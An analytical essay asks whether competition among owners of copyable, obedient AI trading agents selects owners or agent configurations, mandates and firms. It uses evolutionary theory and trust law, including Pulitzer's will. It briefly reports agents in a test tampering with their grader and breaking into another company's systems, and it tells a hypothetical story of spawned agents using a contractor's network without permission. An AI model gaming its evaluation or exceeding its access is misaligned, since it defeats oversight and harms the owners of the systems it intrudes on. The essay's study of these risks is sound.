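# Copyable AI agents and their owners: which of them does competition select?

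## Obedient AI agents, their owners and selection between them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation. It reads, plans, operates other software and may work for hours or days without further instruction. An agent is fully specified by stored data, so anyone who holds the data can make any number of exact copies. Human competitors, such as shopkeepers and fund managers, pass on their ways of doing business through children, apprentices and successors, who pick up some of what they are taught and change the rest. Biologists use the theory of natural selection to explain how populations change when some members leave more copies than others, and several writers have applied the theory to AI. Much of that writing concerns systems that escape human control. A less familiar question is whether competition between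 owners who use obedient agents still selects among the owners, or selects among the agents instead.

### A case with two owners

Suppose that two investors, Adler and Brandt, each run five thousand copies of a trading agent. Fleets of that size exist. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 agents, running at once, had reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares that search to evolution because the agents tried variants, kept the promising ones and passed on what they had found.

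Adler and Brandt have both told their agents to trade within the law and use the profits to buy computing power for more copies. Adler's agents reinvest everything, while Brandt's reinvest half and pay the other half to Brandt's family. Then Adler dies. A trust takes over the accounts, nobody revokes the instructions, and the agents go on trading. If both fleets start with 5,000 agents, and Adler's doubles every year while Brandt's grows by half, then after *t* years Adler's fleet is (4/3)^*t* times as large as Brandt's. After ten years Adler's fleet has about 5.1 million agents and Brandt's has 288,000, so nearly 95% of the agents are working under a dead person's instructions.

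Competition may have selected Adler, whose judgement still guides the fleet, or the instruction to reinvest, which would have had the same effect whoever wrote it. Adler may also simply have had the better trading software. As long as each owner runs a single kind of agent, nobody can tell these explanations apart by watching the market, because every difference between the agents is also a difference between the owners. Observers can tell them apart when an owner dies and the agents carry on, when Brandt starts using a copy of Adler's agent, or when the copies inside one fleet begin to differ and some multiply faster than others.

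The *owner* (economists say "principal") is the person or group whose instructions an agent carries out and whose resources it uses. Adler's death split these roles, because the agents still follow Adler's instructions but now use the trust's money. The *configuration* is everything needed to copy an agent: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), prompt, tools, stored memory and settings. A *standing mandate* is a lasting instruction that an agent keeps carrying out without being given it again, possibly after the person who wrote it has died. If the mandate is in the prompt, as it is in Adler's fleet, copying the configuration also copies the mandate. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent has started to do part of its task, such as reading shipping reports for a trader. Its immediate instructions come from a program, and the owner may never learn that it existed.

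An agent is *obedient* if it does what its owner has instructed, without deception and without goals of its own. The instructions may still be unwise or incomplete. For example, Adler never wrote down when the fleet should stop growing, and an obedient agent does not add that instruction itself.

### Why assume obedience

Real agents do not always obey. In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite a test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Obedience is therefore an idealisation, but assuming it helps separate two problems. If people lose control of AI only because agents lie and rebel, the remedy is to build agents that do neither. That remedy would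 not solve the problem if selection shifts from owners to agents even when every agent obeys.

Estep's *Instrumental succession* (2026) gives a reason to take the case of obedient agents seriously. Theorists of AI risk have long expected a powerful system to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Estep points out that today's leading models have no final goal and instead take on each user's goals in turn. Yet the companies that run the models guard them against interference, improve them and collect money, chips and energy for them. People thus do for the AI what theorists feared it would do for itself, and Estep argues that agency could gradually pass to AI this way. The argument does not rest on natural selection. Estep doubts that selection has much to act on in AI so far, because a regular source of new variation, large populations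 of variants and a cycle of generations all seem scarce or missing.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued in *The Units of Selection* (1970) that a population evolves by natural selection if it meets three conditions: its members differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the conditions.

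Selection requires variation. Among firms, the makers of web browsers offered quite different products. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recalls that Google's Chrome offered extensions and pop-up blocking while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure. The clearest example for AI agents is an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), which set up populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions. All twenty ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in the wording of their prompts. Adler's five thousand exact copies would not meet this condition, so selection could not act among them until something made them differ.

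The second condition is a difference in success. For example, Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. In the experiment, each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One of the simulated markets charged agents one unit for every token, or word fragment, they wrote. Any agent whose balance fell below zero dropped out. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the population's starting average, would lose 209 units each time and go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 would last until the seventeenth.

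The third condition is inheritance, which means that copies must inherit the tendency to succeed. A trading agent that had a lucky quarter may get copied a thousand times, but the copies don't inherit its luck, so the population is no better at trading. Microsoft's next browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so the successful design passed from one company to its rival. Microsoft itself easily survived the loss of its earlier browser. Even before AI, the thing that won or lost in a market was not always the owner. In the experiment, a new agent replaced each bankrupt one, and its prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

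With all three conditions in place, the populations changed quickly. After 25 rounds, agents in the market that charged for tokens wrote 160 tokens on average, about half as many as at the start, and their share of correct answers had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent. In a second market, which charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. To check whether rewording the prompts could by itself have caused the changes, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed and replaced agents at random. Accuracy in those populations drifted upwards if anything, so rewording is a poor explanation for the collapse. Accuracy had no price in the token market, but it fell because agents that write less also calculate worse. In eight of the ten runs of that market, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

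The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so scheming cannot explain any of these results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection among agents can occur without disobedience. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because the researchers wrote the rule for who gets copied and nobody in the simulation played an owner, who might shut down a service that gets nine out of ten sums wrong.

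Lewontin stressed that the three conditions require little. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission. Resources don't have to be scarce either, since two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Adler's and Brandt's fleets could trade in different markets and take no revenue from each other, and the (4/3)^*t* would still hold. For AI in general, Lo and Zhao argue in their paper on coevolution that the conditions are already emerging, because companies multiply models by deploying them, vary them by training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. This partly answers Estep's doubt, but it leaves open how much of the variation is new and how much of the copying humans still deliberately choose.

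### Weak and strong displacement

Anything that varies, reproduces and inherits meets the conditions, and more than one kind of thing can do so at once. Lewontin gives the example of a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. Mutant particles crowd out the normal ones inside its cells, but a mould with only mutant particles dies, so selection among particles favours the mutants while selection among whole organisms works against them. Owners and agents might be related in a similar way, so the claim that selection "moves" from owners to agents could mean either of two things.

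*Weak displacement* means that configurations become units of selection alongside owners. Some configurations spread and others vanish because of how they perform, but owners still rise and fall for their own reasons. One may be richer, another more patient, and a third may switch off a profitable fleet because they dislike what it does. *Strong displacement* means that differences between owners no longer explain which goals and strategies prevail. To tell the two apart, suppose that Adler were still alive and exchanged fleets with Brandt, and that each were free to rewrite the instructions or shut everything down. If the market then developed differently than it would have without the exchange, the owners would still matter, and displacement would be weak at most. Under strong displacement, the same configurations and mandates would spread with or without the exchange.

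Adler's and Brandt's fleets grew at different rates because their owners wanted different things, so Adler's ten-year lead does not meet the demanding standard for strong displacement. The standard is also not met when owners who delegate everything to their agents drive out owners who watch theirs closely, because competition is then selecting for a difference between owners, namely their willingness to delegate. Strong displacement could happen only later, once the remaining owners have all delegated so much that nothing else about them affects the outcome.

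The distinction matters because it affects whether human goals continue to steer what AI does. Brandt's family is the only living beneficiary in the story, and the payments to it are what hold Brandt's fleet back. Any instruction to spend profit on something a person wants, whether a hospital or a holiday, slows growth in the same way unless it also brings in customers, permission or help, as it sometimes will. Lo and Zhao show in a mathematical model that selection can favour AI that serves people, provided that people restore the helpful systems first after a failure and that the systems cannot easily restore themselves. Under weak displacement, owners can also accept slower growth for the sake of what they care about and remain in business. Under strong displacement, accepting slower growth does not change the outcome, and AI carries out whichever mandates copy best, even if no living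 person wants the result.

### Where the question comes from

The idea that machines evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, the English writer Samuel Butler proposed that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He expected people to end up as the machines' domestic animals, though he noted that machines still depended on people to reproduce. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted organisms of human design whose reproduction would be partly under conscious control, so that they would inherit acquired improvements and evolve extremely fast. Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions to AI agents in 2023 and concluded that competition would favour selfish ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that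 people could lose their influence without selfish agents, even if each system did what its designers intended. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), distinguished a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which systems get copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which the environment decides without them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that present AI is thoroughly domesticated, as he recounts in *What Does AI Want?*, and the three responded in *Reply to Boudry*. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for measurable signs that humans no longer decide whether a system gets copied. For the most part these writers set humanity on one side and machines on the other, whereas Adler and Brandt are rivals who each have machines that obey them.

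## What counts as the unit of selection: owner, agent, mandate or firm

Biologists have disagreed for decades about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, partly because they used the phrase "unit of selection" for different things. The same confusion can arise over the claim that selection acts on AI agents instead of their owners. Adler's fleet consists of stored files, an instruction to reinvest and thousands of running programs. An owner or a trust holds the fleet, and in other cases a firm does. Any of these could be a unit of selection in one sense but not in another.

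### Replicators and interactors

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word *replicator* for anything that leaves copies of itself, with genes as the model case, and called the body that houses the genes their *vehicle*. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull pointed out that Dawkins's replicators played two roles, producing copies and influencing, through their effects on the world, how well those copies survived. Hull kept *replicator* for something that passes on its structure directly in copying. He used *interactor* for the second role, meaning something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that its success or failure makes some replicators leave more copies than others. When a fast deer outruns a wolf, the deer is the interactor, and the genes that made it fast are the replicators.

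In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd asks what gets copied and what interacts, and also what benefits from selection in the long run and what carries the adaptations it produces. These four questions may have the same answer, but they don't have to.

The long-run beneficiary of selection, in the narrow sense used here, is the line of descent that selection preserves. For Dawkins, this is a line of genes. In the competition between the two fleets, it would be Adler's line of configurations, even though configurations cannot enjoy anything. Brandt's family benefits from Brandt's fleet in the everyday sense, because it gets half the profits.

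Lloyd distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation". Some biologists use the word for any trait that selection has made more common, such as the dark colouring of peppered moths, which existed before selection increased its share of the population in industrial surroundings. Others reserve it for traits that selection has built up through accumulated redesign, such as the beaks of Darwin's finches, which took on shapes outside their ancestors' range. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market came to answer in half as many tokens. This change resembles the moths' if one of the original twenty prompts already produced such short answers, and the finches' if repeated rewording led to shorter answers than any original prompt produced. Lloyd thinks the most common error in this debate is to assume that an interactor must also have adaptations of its own. One fleet can beat another as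 a whole even if no part of its organisation evolved for that purpose.

Dawkins drew two more distinctions, which an earlier version of Lloyd's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A *germ-line* replicator, such as the DNA in a hen's egg, can start an indefinitely long line of copies, while a *dead-end* replicator, such as the DNA in the hen's wing, cannot. A replicator is *active* if it influences its own chances of being copied. Adler's stored configuration is a germ-line replicator. The copy that a running agent uses is normally a dead end, because it disappears when the agent stops. The instruction to reinvest is active, because following it pays for new copies. A leftover line in the same prompt, about a data feed that no longer exists, is copied just as often but does nothing to cause the copying. For Dawkins, the active germ-line replicator was the unit of selection,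 the thing that adaptations benefit. Lloyd objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* that this merges the question of what benefits with the question of what has the adaptations.

Geneticists also argue about how much of the genome counts as one replicator. Genes that are nearly always inherited together act as a single unit in reproduction. Similarly, as long as Adler's fleet copies its whole configuration, the weights, tools and mandate multiply together, and nobody can say which of them selection favours. If Brandt pastes only the reinvestment instruction into Brandt's own prompt, the mandate has become a separate replicator.

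### Viruses, dandelions and degrees of Darwinism

Hull's definition requires structure to pass directly into the copy. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) considers faithful transmission too strict a requirement and starts from reproduction instead. He understands reproduction broadly enough to cover most ways living things give rise to others. The essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises the book's three kinds of reproducer. A bacterium is a *simple* reproducer, because it divides with its own machinery. An animal is a *collective* reproducer, because it consists of cells that can themselves reproduce. A *scaffolded* reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, relies on machinery that is not its own.

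HIV and other retroviruses show how far this reliance can go. A retrovirus stores its genes as RNA. Once inside a cell, its sequence is copied into the cell's DNA, and the cell then makes new viral RNA and the proteins for new coats. Apart from accidental recycling, no material from the parent ends up in the offspring. Retroviruses still evolve, and Godfrey-Smith counts them among the paradigm cases. An AI configuration is scaffolded too. It cannot copy itself without chips, storage and an operating system, and a person or program has to give the command. That dependence gives owners a chance to intervene, but it does not show that configurations cannot evolve.

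The essay extends the idea from reproduction to action. It defines a *scaffolded agent* as something that achieves its goals only through goal-pursuing machinery that is not its own. Adler's standing mandate fits this description well, since it has no effect until it is in the prompt of a capable model, where it directs thousands of trades.

Adler's five thousand agents are separate, countable things, so they are five thousand individuals, and selection can favour them over Brandt's even though they are all alike. One might object that the fleet is a single thing that grows rather than a population that reproduces. Botanists have the same problem with quaking aspens, whose thousands of trunks can rise from one root system. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the dandelions descended asexually from one fertilised seed form a single scattered individual, much like a large tree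 that has not had to grow a trunk. Godfrey-Smith replies that if every new individual had to be genetically new, identical twins would be one person and bacteria that divide without mutating would only be growing, yet bacteria clearly evolve.

Godfrey-Smith also treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. At one end of the scale are paradigm cases, which can build complicated new structures, and at the other are marginal ones. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), who reviewed the book in a symposium with the same title, set out several of the scale's dimensions:

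- how faithfully offspring inherit;
- how much variation there is;
- how strongly individuals compete to reproduce;
- whether small changes have small effects on success, so that a population can improve step by step;
- how far success depends on an individual's own character.

How often something is copied can depend on its position rather than its quality. Skin cells leave no descendants in the next generation, while the cells that produce eggs may leave many, because of where they sit in the body. An agent that Adler assigned to a booming market might likewise earn more, and be copied more, than an identical agent in a dull one. Competition is also a matter of degree. The rivalry between Adler and Brandt becomes more Darwinian when both fleets need the same scarce chips.

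Populations can also move along the scale. When single cells evolved into bodies, their descendants largely stopped competing with one another, a change Godfrey-Smith calls *de-Darwinizing*. An owner can do something similar to a fleet by making every new agent from one protected master file, so that nothing a running agent does affects what the next one is like.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich place AI well away from the paradigm end of the scale. Developers borrow improvements across lineages, so lines of descent tangle, and they redesign systems in large leaps because they can partly foresee the results. Boudry and Friederich add that this holds whether the designer is a human engineer or an AI that improves itself. This limits how much complicated design one should credit to selection, but a population can still shift quickly towards a variant that somebody designed on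 purpose.

### Six candidates

The table puts each candidate through Lloyd's four questions.

| Candidate | Does it get copied? | Does it meet the environment as a whole? | Can its line persist? | Does it carry adaptations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, and many configurations can share one set | No, a stored file does nothing by itself | Yes, while configurations that use it spread | Mostly skills from training; selection adds more if developers build on the winners |
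| Configuration | Yes, as a whole | Only through its running instances | Yes | Yes, if useful changes build up over many rounds |
| Mandate | Yes, with the configuration or separately | Only through agents that carry it out | Yes, even after its author's death | Possibly, if selection improves its wording |
| Running instance | Poorly; it is usually a dead end | Yes, if its own results decide what gets copied | No, unless it saves something that others load | It displays those of its configuration |
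| Owner | No, though others may learn the owner's strategy | Yes, if the owner's wealth or judgement decides which agents run | Only through heirs and imitators | Mostly skills learned in one lifetime |
| Firm | Rarely as a whole, though others copy its routines | Yes, if it succeeds or fails as one body | Its routines may outlast it | Possibly, if ways of organising improve through selection |

The running instance can be a good interactor, because it places the trades and makes the profit or loss. But it is a poor replicator, because whatever it learned is lost when it stops, unless it wrote the lesson into a memory file that later agents load.

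Whether the instance is the interactor depends on how the accounts are kept. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, each agent had its own balance and went bankrupt alone, so single agents were the interactors. Adler's agents pay into a common account. If money from that account buys more copies whenever the fleet as a whole makes money, the fleet is the interactor, and bad traders in it are copied along with good ones. Adler could change this by giving each agent a separate account, without changing the configuration.

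The table also shows that the claim that selection acts on agents "instead of" owners is imprecise, because it compares candidates for different roles. A configuration is a strong candidate for the replicator, and an owner is a strong candidate for the interactor. Both can be true at once, just as a deer is still an interactor even though its genes are replicators. To take over a role that owners have held, agents would have to become the interactors.

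### Counting agents

The table assumes that an observer can tell one agent from another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard that can be with a story set in 2030. A householder asks an AI assistant, a future version of Claude, to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on another company's model. A group of small Qwen agents probes the router and consults a network-mapping service, while an Alexa system coordinates with the swarm. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the Claude that approved one of the routes. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each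 had its own task and memory.

The count matters to lawyers because they need to know whom to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues call tracing an AI's action to a human *thin* identification. *Thick* identification picks out the AI actor itself, as something with stable and coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the actor that misbehaved.

Evolutionary explanations require less. Godfrey-Smith asks only that we know who came from whom and roughly where one individual ends and the next begins. Prieto argues in *Individuality and Selection Redux* that a unit of selection need not be an individual at all. The seventeen new Claudes are an easy case by Godfrey-Smith's standard, because they all have the same parent. Cases are harder when agents pool what they have learned. If three agents write to one memory file and a fourth starts up from it, the fourth has several parents, which may run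 on different companies' models. To tell which configuration is spreading, one then has to decide how much a configuration can change before it counts as a different one.

Arbel and colleagues would settle the boundaries by law. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold money and computing power, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI managers would have reason to give control only to agents that share their goals. They predict that A-corps that gave it out carelessly would squander their resources and die out, leaving those that pursue coherent goals. If this is right, legislators can decide what the interactor is, on a larger scale than Adler does by choosing how to keep the accounts. The prediction may be too simple, though, since human corporations can survive for a long time with departments that work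 against each other.

### Swapping owners and configurations

Suppose Adler is still alive, and each owner tries both Adler's configuration, X, and Brandt's, Y. Each trial starts with 5,000 agents in the same market and lasts a year. The table gives the final number of agents, in thousands, for four imaginary worlds.

| | Adler with X | Adler with Y | Brandt with X | Brandt with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
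| Success follows the configuration | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Success follows the owner | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Owner and configuration each add something | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Only one pairing succeeds | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Before any swap, Adler reaches 9 with X and Brandt reaches 5 with Y in all four worlds. The worlds differ after the swap. In the top row, X still reaches 9 and Y still reaches 5 whoever holds them, so competition favours X. In the second row, Adler reaches 9 with either configuration. Selection may still favour Adler's strategy there, but X spreads only because Adler happens to use it.

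In the third world, changing from Y to X adds two thousand agents under either owner, and changing from Brandt to Adler adds two thousand with either configuration. In the last world, X adds four thousand under Adler and none under Brandt. X and Adler each still add two thousand on average, so the averages don't distinguish the two worlds. Subtracting the gain from X under Brandt from the gain from X under Adler gives zero in the first three worlds and four thousand in the last. Statisticians call this an interaction effect. The extra four thousand agents exist only because Adler and X were paired, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two. The pair can be treated as the interactor, since Lloyd's test for interaction at a higher level is that the effect does not reduce to effects at a lower one.

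In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) applies the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, to firms made up of people and AI agents. Average fitness multiplied by the change in average performance equals the covariance of fitness and performance between firms plus the average covariance within them. Harré splits the part within firms into selection among people, selection among AI agents and a cross term, which is positive when people prosper where the AI performs well or the AI prospers where people perform well. Harré notes that using covariances requires no assumptions about causes. A large cross term would therefore show that the fortunes of people and AI are linked, but not why.

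The same warning applies to contextual analysis, a statistical method biologists use to estimate how much an individual's success depends on its own traits and how much on its group's. Heisler and Damuth, who helped introduce the method, wrote in 1987 that it cannot demonstrate causal relationships by itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An actual swap is better evidence because someone changes the owner and keeps the configuration the same.

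Even so, a swap doesn't separate the effects of a configuration's parts or of an owner's attributes. Configuration X includes both a model and a mandate, and Adler brings money and contacts as well as judgement. To find out whether the instruction to reinvest explains the nine, one would have to move only that instruction. The result also holds only for the owners who took part. If Adler and Brandt both leave everything to their agents, exchanging them changes nothing and gives the top row, even though a more watchful owner might have made a great difference.

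### Firms and routines

Economists faced the question of the unit of selection before AI agents existed. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) restates the comparison in Hull's terms, with routines as replicators and the firm as their interactor, because what happens to the firm in the market determines what becomes of its routines. The paper defines a routine as an organised group's disposition to respond to certain cues in a certain way, not as the behaviour itself, so a firm that closes for the weekend still has its routines. Similarly, a stored configuration for AI agents remains when none of them is running.

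Hodgson and Knudsen also recognise selection inside firms, because a routine that nobody uses will decay while the firm carries on. The firm is therefore the interactor only to the extent that its routines succeed or fail together. A company that switches off individual agents according to what each has earned makes those agents interactors.

If routines are the replicators, owners never were. Competition between shops spread or eliminated ways of running a shop without copying shopkeepers. A configuration that replaces those ways of working takes over a role that no owner ever had. This is a good objection to the phrase "displacing owners", and it defeats any claim that configurations have succeeded owners as the replicators.

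Strong displacement can still hold if owners were never replicators, because they could influence which strategies prevailed without being replicators. Hodgson and Knudsen describe routines as resting on individuals with the right habits, so when someone leaves, the replacement may have to learn those habits. A learner forms a similar habit by imitating what another person does, without copying whatever is in that person's brain, and can pick up unrelated quirks or later modifications. Between firms, a routine usually spreads through employees who change jobs or through consultants, and it has to fit the receiving firm's culture. Owners can influence each of these steps by whom they hire, what they teach and what they refuse to adopt.

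An AI configuration can spread without heirs, employees or successors, and far more exactly than a strategy passed on through them. Owners could therefore lose influence over what gets copied and which strategies succeed. How much they lose depends on how much of their strategy those people used to preserve.

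## How owners pass on their strategies

Owners who want their way of doing business to continue after they die can rely on people or documents. Children grow up with it, successors train in it and employees learn it on the job. Wills, trust deeds and company charters record it, but someone still has to read them and carry them out. Both methods can pass on the owner's money almost intact, but they preserve the owner's intentions much less faithfully.

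### Children and chosen successors

The best measurements of how closely children resemble their parents concern attitudes, not business strategies. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) uses a large German household survey to compare 3,751 children, aged 25 on average, with both their parents. Interviewers questioned family members separately, asking them to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and to say how far they agreed with three statements about trusting others.

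The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If a mother was one standard deviation more willing to take risks than other mothers, her child was on average 0.165 standard deviations more willing than other children whose fathers had the same attitude. The figure for fathers was 0.157. For trust, the figures were 0.243 for mothers and 0.161 for fathers. Together, both parents' answers accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in children's willingness to take risks and 12 per cent in their trust. Parents who took more risks in driving than in money matters tended to have children with the same pattern. The resemblance between parents and children also persisted among children who had left home.

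A parent's figure for risk rises by about half, to roughly 0.24, if one ignores the other parent, because couples tend to resemble each other. Suppose Adler is one standard deviation bolder than average. Adler's child would then be expected to be 0.24 standard deviations bolder than average, and a grandchild 0.06, if the attitude passes only from parent to child at the same rate. Even if competition left only bold owners in business, their heirs would be much closer to the average. A single survey answer is a noisy measure, so the true resemblance is probably stronger. But an heir may share Adler's taste for risk and still invest the money in something Adler would have hated.

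Parents seem to pass on politics and religion more faithfully, at least while their children live at home. According to Deseret News, Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* (2023) found that 81 per cent of Republican parents and 89 per cent of Democratic parents have a teenager who shares their party. Among Protestant, Catholic and religiously unaffiliated parents, between 81 and 86 per cent of each group have a teenager who matches them on religion. Some of these matches would occur without any influence from parents, because families live among people like themselves. However, *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* (Dolan, 2020) describes research which found that fewer than half of Americans adopt their parents' party.

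One reason for the losses is that children have to work out what their parents think before they can agree with it. *House party* (Smith and Wang, 2025) cites earlier work that separates these two steps, and children can depart from their parents at either one. The study itself covers more than 683,000 Florida households with a registered voter aged 18 to 20. These voters' party choices were related to those of older people in the household, but also to those of people their own age. The voter records don't show who is related to whom, but the pattern suggests that part of what looks like inheritance is horizontal transmission between peers.

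A business owner can choose a successor, and many choose a relative. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2007) examined more than 5,000 changes of chief executive in Danish companies. Families may prefer to hand over a firm when it is in a particular condition, which could distort a direct comparison of relatives with outsiders. The study therefore used the sex of the departing executive's first child. Companies were more likely to stay under family management if that child was a boy, and the child's sex should have had little other connection with profits. Handing over to a relative lowered operating profit, measured as a share of the firm's assets, by at least four percentage points. This shows that a relative can take over a company without acquiring the ability to run it well. It does not show that the heirs abandoned the old strategy, since some may have kept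 it after it had stopped working.

### Binding the future

Wealth is much easier to inherit than a strategy. Whatever remains after taxes and debts goes to somebody, and some American trusts can shelter a fortune from creditors for generations. But Brandt's children could inherit the whole fleet and still drop the strategy by changing one line of the prompt so that the agents pay out all their profits.

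Owners have several ways to prevent this. A will normally takes effect once, when an executor distributes the property. A trust can last much longer. Its creator, the *settlor*, transfers property to trustees, who must manage it on the settlor's terms for the beneficiaries. A foundation has its own board and a stated purpose, and a company's charter can give a founder's family extra votes. In all of these, living people decide how to apply the founder's words to circumstances the founder never saw.

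English law has limited this kind of control since the seventeenth century through the *rule against perpetuities*. Under its classic form, a future right to property must take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner created it. Adler could tie up the fleet for a newborn relative's lifetime plus 21 years, or roughly a century. Many American states have since weakened or abolished the rule. *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner, 2010) reports that the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and scholars, called the movement for perpetual trusts ill advised in 2010. An article excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes the control that American law gives the dead as unique among modern legal systems.

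Charitable trusts could last forever even under the old rule. Courts have a different power over them, known as *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". If a charitable purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a judge can replace it with a similar one. Judges don't use the power merely because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help the needy in one Californian county. The trust became so valuable that its trustees wanted to spend some of the money in other counties, but the court didn't allow it.

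Most other trusts used to need identifiable beneficiaries who could go to court. According to *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026), the law now also permits trusts for animals, frozen human remains and non-charitable purposes, and most likely for maintaining an AI companion forever. Crawford argues that the old requirement mainly served as enforcement, by ensuring that someone with a legal claim could watch the trustees. If Adler left the fleet to a trust whose only purpose was to keep it growing, there might be no such person.

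### What happened to Pulitzer's newspaper

Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911, owned newspapers in New York and St. Louis. He put his shares in both companies into a trust, with his three sons as trustees. They could sell the St. Louis shares whenever they thought best, but he forbade them ever to sell the shares in the company that published the New York *World*. He gave his descendants the duty of "preserving, perfecting and perpetuating" the paper and wanted them to run it as he had, "from motives higher than mere gain".

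In 1930 the company's three New York papers lost almost $2 million, even though the managers had cut costs by $1.25 million. The reserves would have lasted three more months at most. The sons asked a New York court to let them sell, and the judge, Foley, agreed. He reasoned in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* that in an emergency a court can read a power to sell into a will, even one that prohibits the sale. He concluded that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been to provide his children with a fair income and to leave the fortune undiminished for the next generation. Foley thought a man of such business ability could not have wanted the papers to continue out of "mere vanity" until they had used up the trust.

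In February 1931 the Scripps-Howard group bought the papers for about $5 million and merged them into its own evening paper, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *New York Paper* (1931). A group of veteran employees had also made an offer, but Foley ruled that the court had no authority to choose between buyers.

In another ruling on the estate three years later, *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, Foley (1934) observed that Pulitzer had designed family control of *The World* to last as long as the rule against perpetuities allowed. It lasted less than twenty years. "Economic necessity destroyed Mr. Pulitzer's program," Foley wrote. The sale also cancelled the clauses that gave the paper's editors a share of the trust's income.

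A dominant purpose of family income is hard to reconcile with "motives higher than mere gain". Foley may have been right about what Pulitzer would have wanted in 1931, but nobody could ask him. The remaining money stayed in the trust for his family, and the newspaper he had made the rule for disappeared. Foley cited an earlier case, the 1893 sale of the *New York Times*, which a court had approved although one of the paper's largest shareholders had forbidden his executors to sell his stock.

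### An executor that obeys

Pulitzer's instruction failed to bind his sons because they could ask a judge to reinterpret it. If obedient AI agents had run the company under the same instruction, and nobody could overrule them, they would have looked for savings, as the sons did, and then published until the money ran out. *The World* would still have closed, but the trust would also have lost its stake in the company. The human trustees gave up the purpose to save what they could of the money. Obedient agents would not do that, so a mandate that loses money ends in bankruptcy, while a profitable one can continue unchanged long after a human trustee would have begun to doubt it. Adler's trustees, for example, might eventually have questioned the purpose of the growth.

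Several writers have imagined such executors. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, a person signs an "agentic will". Once witnesses confirm the person's death, the will starts an AI agent that acts for them indefinitely without being able to consult them.

The estate lawyer Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, proposes a more flexible method, in which a settlor would train a model on emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions so that it could decide new cases as the settlor would have. Murphy suggests that Pulitzer's trustees could have used such a model to find out what he wanted. It might have helped, but they could not have checked its answer against Pulitzer himself, and the answer would have depended on which of his papers were used to train it.

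In China, an AI persona of the late adviser Zhang Xuefeng went on giving advice. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026), which studied discussions of the persona on a single platform, found that living people still had to interpret the records and supply current knowledge. The material they put into the persona also shaped what Zhang appeared to recommend. A model of a dead owner may therefore shift the work of reinterpretation from the trustees to whoever maintains the model.

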